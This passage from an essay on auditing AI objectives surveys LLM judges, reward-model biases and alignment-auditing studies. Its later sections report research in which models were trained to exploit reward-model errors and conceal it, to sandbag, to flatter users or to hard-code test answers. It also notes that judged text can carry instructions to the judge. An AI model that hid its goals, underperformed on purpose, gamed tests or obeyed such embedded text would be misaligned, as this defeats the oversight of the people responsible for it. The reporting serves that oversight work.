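| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score 46.3% and still get each individual policy right most of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each would get all five right about 47% of the time.

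Comparing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which OpenAI made by training the first model further, is more useful for judging whether people can audit a policy by reading it. Given the same policies, gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%. The further training therefore changed many verdicts, and nobody could have predicted those changes from the policies alone.

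OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a written policy, takes too much time and computing power to run on all of a platform's content. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, especially for complex risks. Those classifiers have no readable policy, and perhaps they are more accurate in such cases because their training labels reflect conventions that the policy's writers never put into words.

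### How far judges agree on the same text

Models given the same written criteria can reach different verdicts, which suggests that the text doesn't settle every case. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave the same written scoring criteria to three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.577 for ratings of news summaries and 0.375 for decisions on whether replies in medical conversations met given criteria. Some models also gave different scores when Han and Kim repeated the same call. On the summaries, GPT-6 Luna had a run-to-run disagreement of 0.246, while Claude Haiku 4.5, with randomness set to the minimum, was almost perfectly consistent.

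Disagreement between judges can change which output a best-of-n system selects if they rank the candidates differently, but not if one judge gives every candidate one point less than the other. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, provides evidence that judges differ in their rankings. When three models scored factual correctness, their scores had an alpha of 0.68 on answers to questions and 0.55 on summaries. The correlations between their rankings were almost the same as these values, so differences in strictness alone do not explain the disagreement.

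Narrow criteria can produce much better agreement. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares separate judgments by the model GPT-OSS-20B and human annotators on whether responses satisfied 664 rubric items. They agreed on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). The annotators were two of the paper's authors, who presumably knew what each item was for, so this may be close to the best case. Asking yes-or-no questions does not ensure agreement, since the medical criteria in Han and Kim's study also had yes-or-no answers.

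Model judges can also agree with each other but differ from people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three human raters on questions about culture. For ratings of task quality, the correlation between models and humans was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation among the humans. For two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that missing background knowledge is part of the reason. Judges came closest to human raters when a rubric pointed to something visible in the text. They diverged from them, all in the same direction, when a score level depended on knowledge that the raters had and the rubric left out. When scoring essays by language learners, for example, it helps to know how learners usually write. The study could not determine whether the judges were reading the rubrics too literally,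 had picked up similar assumptions in training, or were reluctant to give top scores.

Han and Kim tried to improve their rubrics without collecting new human judgments. They divided the rubrics into 75 clauses, identified those that caused the most disagreement among judges, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses. On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069, while rewriting the others barely changed it. Agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. On the medical conversations and a third dataset of chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

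On one dataset, clearer wording made the judges agree more with one another, but not with people. Someone who edits a policy and sees the judges agree more could easily mistake this for a successful correction. Han and Kim had also hoped to use simple programs to check some clauses, which would have made those parts of the objective fully readable. They offered four programs, for faults such as repetition and cut-off endings, but Claude found no clause that any of them could check.

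### When principles conflict

A policy with several principles may not specify which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a model can answer a health question with "Take an aspirin" or "See a doctor". A principle of being helpful favours the first answer, and a principle of referring people to experts favours the second. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom this leaves to whoever judges the outputs, whether a person or a model.

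To measure it, they applied 21 principles to pairs of replies from two safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Human annotators had already chosen the better reply in each pair. GPT-4o considered one principle at a time and decided which reply it favoured, if either. Buyl and colleagues then sorted the pairs into three groups:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other;
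- conflict, where at least two principles favour different replies;
- indifference, where no principle favours either reply.

The principles were found to conflict in 15 to 20% of pairs. They leave more pairs than this undecided, because they also give a judge no guidance when none of them favors either option.

Buyl and colleagues next estimated how each annotator resolved the conflicts. They gave each principle *c* a weight *w*_c, fitted so that the annotator's probability of siding with *c* over principle *d* is as close as possible to σ(*w*_c − *w*_d). This is the formula used to train reward models, with principles in place of replies. The weights rank the principles by priority, and the distance between two annotators is the share of principle pairs they rank in opposite orders.

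On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o ranked 35% of principle pairs differently from the human annotators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-V3 53%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 25%, 22% and 16%. These models are no longer current, but the method shows what a list of principles can leave out. Reading the 21 principles would not have revealed that DeepSeek-V3 was the furthest of the three from human priorities on one dataset and the closest on the other.

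Where there was a consensus among the principles, human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases on the Anthropic data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because the annotators had not been working from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favoured. When GPT-4o itself chose between the replies, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, because the consensus came from its own judgments. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion.

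The writer of a policy can reduce this freedom by stating which principles take priority. Making the principles more specific could also reduce conflicts between them, but Buyl and colleagues warn that this may leave more cases where no principle applies.

### Whether the stated reasons explain the verdict

Model judges can produce reasons as well as verdicts, which might help people see how a judge interprets a policy. OpenAI says developers can review gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought to understand its decisions. But OpenAI also warns in its technical report that the chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens. A developer who finds an invented rule in the reasoning can't tell from the text alone whether it affected the verdict.

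A judge's reasons may be accurate and still not explain its verdict. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay marked by three models and three human raters. All six noticed the same missing citation. One human marked the essay strictly, the other two put it in the upper band, and the models put it in the middle. The marking regulation did not cover the case, so each mark was consistent with it. The models' comments correctly identified the omission but did not explain why the candidate should lose that many marks for it.

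Asking for an explanation doesn't necessarily improve the verdict either. In Han and Kim's study, the official grading prompt for the medical conversations calls for an explanation first, and its verdicts matched physicians' verdicts less well than those from any other version of the rubric. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the explanation may not have been the cause.

The reasons a model gives can also leave out what influenced its verdict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who put hints in prompts, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not very worried, because a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints and because they did not see the effect when they tried similar prompts with GPT-4.

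That point about prompts does not carry over to scorers. A scorer's prompt always includes the text it has to judge, and that text can contain instructions to the judge or a claim that it complies with the policy. OpenAI tested a related weakness with user messages designed to make its models output a phrase that a higher-priority message forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.728 out of 1 for resisting, and the smaller one scored 0.512. The test covered chat, a use OpenAI does not recommend for these models, so their scores may differ when they classify content.

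Experiments can provide better evidence of what led a model to a decision than reading its stated reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that the pros and cons GPT-4 lists for a plan would reliably match how it would change the plan in different circumstances. Developers can test a similar prediction for a policy judge by removing the policy sentence its reasoning cites and rerunning the case several times. If the verdict stays the same, the judge did not need that sentence to reach it.

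## Learned reward models as objectives

A learned reward model has no policy sentences to remove, and its scores come without reasons. But anyone with a copy can use it to score any text, as Lambert did with a few sentence fragments. Researchers have tested reward models systematically in this way.

### From comparisons to a score

Most developers train reward models with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each competitor has a positive strength λ, and the first beats the second with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) (*TODO*, 2024). When the competitors are replies and each reply's score *r* is the natural logarithm of its strength, this probability equals σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), the expression that reward models use.

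Each training example consists of a prompt *x*, the reply *y*⁺ that a person chose, and the reply *y*⁻ that the person rejected. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss:

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

If the chosen reply scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen reply scores 2 points less, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the weights mostly in response to pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

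The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.4 has no meaning by itself. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which needs only the order of the scores. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that later optimisation needs only a correct ranking. However, a single score per reply cannot represent some patterns of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tries to remove this limitation.

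Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so although it is separate from the generator, its weights are no easier to read. An auditor could read the training comparisons instead, but couldn't be sure from them what the model will do. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose training data included Anthropic's set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model learned much of what the data was meant to teach. With other features equal, it scored a harmless text 2.09 points higher than a harmful one. An earlier version, trained without Anthropic's data, had scored the harmless text 0.85 points lower than the harmful one. Yet in 26% of Anthropic's pairs, the final model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected.

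Some of these disagreements may be errors in the human labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs. It agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed. Someone reading the comparisons would have trouble predicting which ones the reward model would contradict.

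### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were from the top twenty on the original RewardBench. Some were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, and others on Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000.

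Two models from the same developer produced very different lists. The one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring entries were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

Words for groups of people also scored near the bottom. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, −11.31; only a programming command scored lower. The Gemma-based model gave "blacks" −9.25, close to its score for "killers" and the same as for "pathologist". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected replies in the training data, but that data is poorly documented, so this is hard to check.

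A low score might only mean that a group of people is an odd answer to the question. However, the researchers also searched for the lowest-scoring replies of two and three tokens, and "Jews" appeared in the results for both the worst thing ever and the greatest. The model apparently penalises the word whatever the reply implies about the group. If the same holds for longer text, which the study did not test, a best-of-n system with this scorer would tend to discard ordinary replies that mention these groups.

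For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. They ranked more than 7,000 topics by these choices and by each model's scores. The average correlation between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking was 0.29 by Kendall's tau, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

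| Topic | Rank from users' choices | Average rank across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The website's users are not a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, "Which do you rank higher?" These differences could account for much of the low overall correlation, but they are a less convincing explanation for a gap of more than 6,000 places on a single topic.

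The scores also depended on the question's wording, though replacing "greatest" with "best" had little effect. With "worst", negative words scored higher, as they should, but the ranking was not an exact reversal of the one for "best". Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few evasive ones, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. For "best", nine of the ten models separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words; for "worst", the average showed the opposite pattern, but only five models did. Christian and colleagues compare this with framing effects in people, who give more weight to an option's good features when choosing and to its bad ones when rejecting. An auditor therefore can't deduce the scores for one wording from the scores for its opposite.

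Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This may be partly because positive words are more common in English. With sentiment controlled for, the effect held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the evidence is good only for "worst".

The researchers repeated the test on ordinary language models, ranking tokens by the probability that the model would begin its reply with them. The results were messier, with words like "The" and "A" high on many lists, presumably because so many replies can start with them. Adding the results for "best" and "worst" had brought out evasive answers and taboo words in the reward models, but not in the language models. Subtracting one from the other worked better and gave the newer, larger models something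 like the reward models' scale from "love" to "despair". Christian and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might have helped, but a reward model is still more convenient to test because it rates a token as a complete reply.

### Values from the base model

The token search did not show why one model favoured love and the other freedom. Across the ten models, the choice of base model explained little once the researchers had accounted for benchmark rank. But the same developer had trained these two models on the same preference data, which suggested that the difference came from their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

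They repeated the search on the same ten models with 54 versions of the question and sorted the results with psychologists' word lists. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom". Another covers communion, the forming and keeping of relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". In the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama-based models favoured communion less strongly, with averages of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

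The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They repeated the token search every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then levelled off without closing. They also found the same difference in the probabilities of the original language models, before any reward training.

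In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Another developer's models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases as well.

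This is better evidence than the comparison of existing models, because only the base model varied within each pair. It comes from small models, one-word answers and two kinds of value, so the size of the effect on full replies is unknown. But it shows that someone who read every comparison in the training data and every line of the training code would still miss part of the objective. To learn what a reward model favours, they would also need to find out which language model it started from and test the trained reward model.

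### Changing one feature at a time

For full replies, an auditor can compare the reward model's scores for two versions of the same reply that differ in a single feature. If the scores differ, the feature is probably the reason. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

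For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote replies to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, for instance by stating in technical language that exercise helps maintain blood pressure. It then rewrote each new version to remove the feature. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided which was better. Comparing a rewrite with the original reply would mix the feature's effect with any other style changes that rewriting introduced.

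The four reward models in the study disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They strongly favoured list-like replies, but so did people, and they disagreed on that feature only about 15% of the time. A consistent preference for a feature therefore doesn't by itself show an error, since people may share it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how well the amount of a feature predicted which reply people and a reward model chose. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the exaggerated features, and +0.36 for the reward model, which moderately favoured them.

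The training data partly explains the biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one reply had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its training loss by learning even a slight preference like these, and may then apply it where people would not. Further training on pairs that penalise a feature reduced some of the biases.

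The study covered single questions in English and used only 100 pairs per feature. Its main limitation as an audit is that the researchers chose the five features in advance. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and found that known problems, such as a bias towards length, persisted. They also found new problems, including a bias towards the styles of particular language models.

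### Automated explanations

Some researchers now use language models to suggest which features to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had one propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to replies with made-up content or redundant spacing, a feature few people would have thought to check. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also work without a preset list of features, using the reward model itself to guide a search for its failures.

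*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one reply above another. The language model receives the prompt and both replies, with the higher-scoring one identified, and writes short descriptions of what the reward model might be rewarding. To test each description, another model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score if the description is correct, and removes it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score.

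In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to replies that open with a direct answer. The weaker reply contradicted itself by suggesting that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from the stronger reply lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both results supported the explanation. The first also showed how much a good opening can add to the score of a reply with a serious error, since the edited reply still suggested that cattle have wings.

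He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then to favour explanations that had passed both tests over ones that had not. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of replies, with three explanations per pair, for each of three reward models. The ranges below cover the three reward models and, for the trained explainer, three versions built on different language models.

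| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 38–48% |
| GPT-4o without this training | 35–38% |
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |

Training helped, and three runs with different random seeds gave almost the same results. But even the best version failed at least one of the two tests more than half the time. Some failures may come from poor edits rather than poor explanations, although two language models rated a sample of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average.

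The explanations did much better on another measure. A language model given only an explanation and the two replies picked the higher-scoring reply 82 to 92% of the time. An explanation can accurately describe how two replies differ without identifying what changed the score, so a person who finds such explanations convincing should still run the edits.

He et al. extracted six possible biases from 50 pairs of replies scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, formal wording, repeating details from the user's question, and adding precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. To illustrate the last, they add "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the prompt, to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy". These descriptions are specific enough for an auditor to measure each bias with a new set of paired replies, which is hard to do with a broad label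 such as "clarity".

### Replies that nobody has scored

Each of these methods can show that a reward model has a specific bias on the texts the researchers tried, but none can rule out serious errors on other texts.

The exhaustive search comes closest, but only for very short replies. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token replies and more than 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, it produced a high-scoring jumble that began "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!" Such a search can prove that a bad reply with a high score exists, but if it finds none, there may still be one among the replies it didn't check.

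Paired tests have a similar gap. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) introduced the earlier method in the comparison with RewardExplainer, which looks for edits that reverse a verdict but cannot guarantee finding one. A reward model can also pass a paired test and still show the bias in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested four reward models on replies with and without the word "AI", and all four gave lower average scores to the replies that contained it. But when the same models were used for best-of-n on another generator's replies, the replies with the bias had higher average scores. Perhaps those replies also had other qualities that the reward models favoured, which a paired test would have held constant.

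Random sampling allows a more general statement. Suppose an auditor scores 3,000 randomly drawn replies and finds no bad reply with a high score. She can be 95% confident that such replies make up less than about 0.1% of what this generator produces for these prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a best-of-n call that draws 400 replies would include at least one such reply about a third of the time, and would return it if no other reply scored higher. Her estimate also stops applying if the operator changes the generator or users start asking different questions.

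## Finding a goal that exists only in the weights

Someone auditing a reward model knows which component holds the objective and can use it to score any text. If a system has no scorer, the auditor has to infer what the generator favours from its replies, its internal activity or the way its developers trained it, and has no known answer to check that inference against. To measure how well auditors do, researchers therefore deliberately train a goal into a model, then ask people or AI agents to identify it without being told what it is.

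### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind. They made up 52 errors in the reward models that developers use for RLHF, and trained a language model to exploit these errors. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and penalise Kotlin code that uses nullable types, which allow a variable to be empty.

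The training had three stages. In the first, according to Anthropic's account of a later replication, the researchers continued the model's training on synthetic documents about the 52 errors, using plain text instead of chat format to imitate additional pretraining. The later stages taught the model to exploit the errors and to conceal this when asked. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, calls the training a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

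Four teams then investigated the model with prompts and with tools for examining its internal activity. Three of them received the weights and a sample of the training data. One prompting method from the game makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep something out of its replies may still reveal it when writing as a user.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that even tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team. It also describes a less successful game, in which two of the five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. The auditors had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

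People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, methods from the original game have also informed audits of production models.

### Repeating the search with an AI agent

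Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which made four models per behaviour.

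The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses to be right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
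| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplies many different openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write many different user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue many texts without chat formatting | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with chat alone. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

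One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it through chat, but when the tool made the model write user messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

A useful clue did not always lead the agent to the answer. Another model hard-coded answers to test cases when it could not solve a programming problem. An interpretability tool picked out internal features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a clue that was close to the truth. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might have used the clue better.

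Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When models had learned it from documents, the text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When models had learned it from conversations and received the more effective training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know which of these cases a real model resembles.

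### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The agent's tools needed only the finished model, but an auditor who also has the version from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

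One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. With the amplified difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". Agents given this kind of information were more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models.

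Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, does not need access to internal activity. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that a standard formula converts into a probability. Kocher and colleagues feed the same web text to both versions and calculate, for each token *v* after each stretch of text *x*,

Δ*ᵥ*(*x*) = ℓ*ᵥ*(*x*) in the fine-tuned model − ℓ*ᵥ*(*x*) in the original model

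where ℓ*ᵥ*(*x*) is the token's logit. They suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and listing the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position. The tokens that appear on the most lists are the result.

They applied this to the public replication of Marks and colleagues' model, which had also been trained to hide its objective. "AI" appeared on about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" on 14.9% and "chocolate" on 12.5%. One pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 errors, without anyone having to guess what to ask. Other texts revealed other errors. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched an error about Spanish replies, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched one about expressing probabilities.

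These tokens are leads to investigate. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" learns to look at Kotlin code, but not that the model avoids nullable types. Kocher and colleagues also had the list of 52 errors to match the tokens against. Without that list, an auditor would have to work out that "chocolate" matters and that the numeral "1", which appeared slightly more often, does not.

Both comparison methods require the earlier model, so outsiders can use them only if the developer releases it or provides equivalent access. The methods also cannot detect anything the two versions share. If pretraining gave a model some tendency, as it gave the Gemma-based reward models their preference for words like "love", comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would not reveal it.

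### Inferring objectives from training checkpoints

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that uses much more of the training history. It needs the reward signal that drove the training and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning. From these it produces a short list of objectives in ordinary language, with a weight for each.

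Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time. It first finds prompts where the current list predicts the rewards badly. A language model reads the replies that successive checkpoints gave to these prompts and suggests what the training might be encouraging. A second model scores replies on each suggestion, and Obj-Disco selects the one that most reduces the prediction error. It adds this objective to the list only if several judge models give similar scores for it and the average score follows a regular trend over training.

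To test a list of discovered objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on them and scored its replies with the original reward signal. The new model consistently earned more than 90% of the original model's reward. A list can pass this test and still be incomplete. In a case study with a public reward model for helpfulness, the most worrying objective on one list, "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", had a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific, clear advice and 0.27 for longer replies. A list without that objective might have reproduced the reward almost as well.

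The researchers therefore also counted how often Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in this case study. It found one in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% when choosing from 15 objectives that people had written in advance. Asking a language model to propose a list from one random sample of replies never found one. The intermediate checkpoints seemed to matter. Obj-Disco found the misaligned behaviour in one of four trials with only the first and last checkpoints, compared with three of four for the full method, but these are too few trials to measure the difference precisely.

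A developer who has the reward signal will often have the reward model too, and can query it directly. The 90% figure therefore measures how well Obj-Disco recovers an objective that was in a separate component during training. It is not evidence that auditors could do as well with a goal for which nobody has a reward signal.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The studies so far don't compare a goal in the generator's weights with the same goal in a separate scorer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of reward model using the same language models, comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss.

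An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind. The network turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers *h*, called the hidden representation, and its scoring layer multiplies these by learned weights *u* and adds up the results:

*r*_EX(*x*, *y*) = *u* · *h*(*x*, *y*)

An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its reward depends on how much training has changed the probability of a reply:

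*r*_IM(*x*, *y*) = β ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is usually the probability from the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. If β is 0.1 and training makes a reply four times as likely, its reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. A reply that becomes less likely has a negative reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, uses this formula in the loss that trains the generator, so the preferences directly shape the generator's weights.

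Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the preferred reply received the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples with replies paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
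| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when replies resembled the training examples in meaning but used different words, while the implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this second result to future work.

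A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked agreement above disagreement every time, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to favour particular words for agreeing.

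This happens because training an implicit model raises the probability of the exact words in the preferred reply. At each point in that reply, other words that would have fitted lose probability, and many of them belong to paraphrases. In the rejected reply, the alternatives gain probability instead. Training can therefore lower the reward of a reply that means the same as the preferred one.

For an explicit model, one small training step on a pair (*y*⁺, *y*⁻) changes the score of a new reply *y*′ to a prompt *x*′ in proportion to

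*h*(*x*′, *y*′) · (*h*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *h*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The score rises if the new reply's representation is closer to the preferred reply's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the preferred reply also gets a higher score, even if the two share no words. This derivation assumes that training doesn't change the hidden representations. Training did change them in the experiments, but the results still fit the explanation.

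Others had suggested that implicit models do worse because the same weights must also learn to generate good replies. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit models, but never generated a valid one. Their reward depends on the change in a reply's probability, and a reply that becomes ten times as likely may still be too rare to appear. An auditor who only reads a model's replies could therefore miss much of what its implicit reward favours.

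### How much a separate scorer helps an auditor

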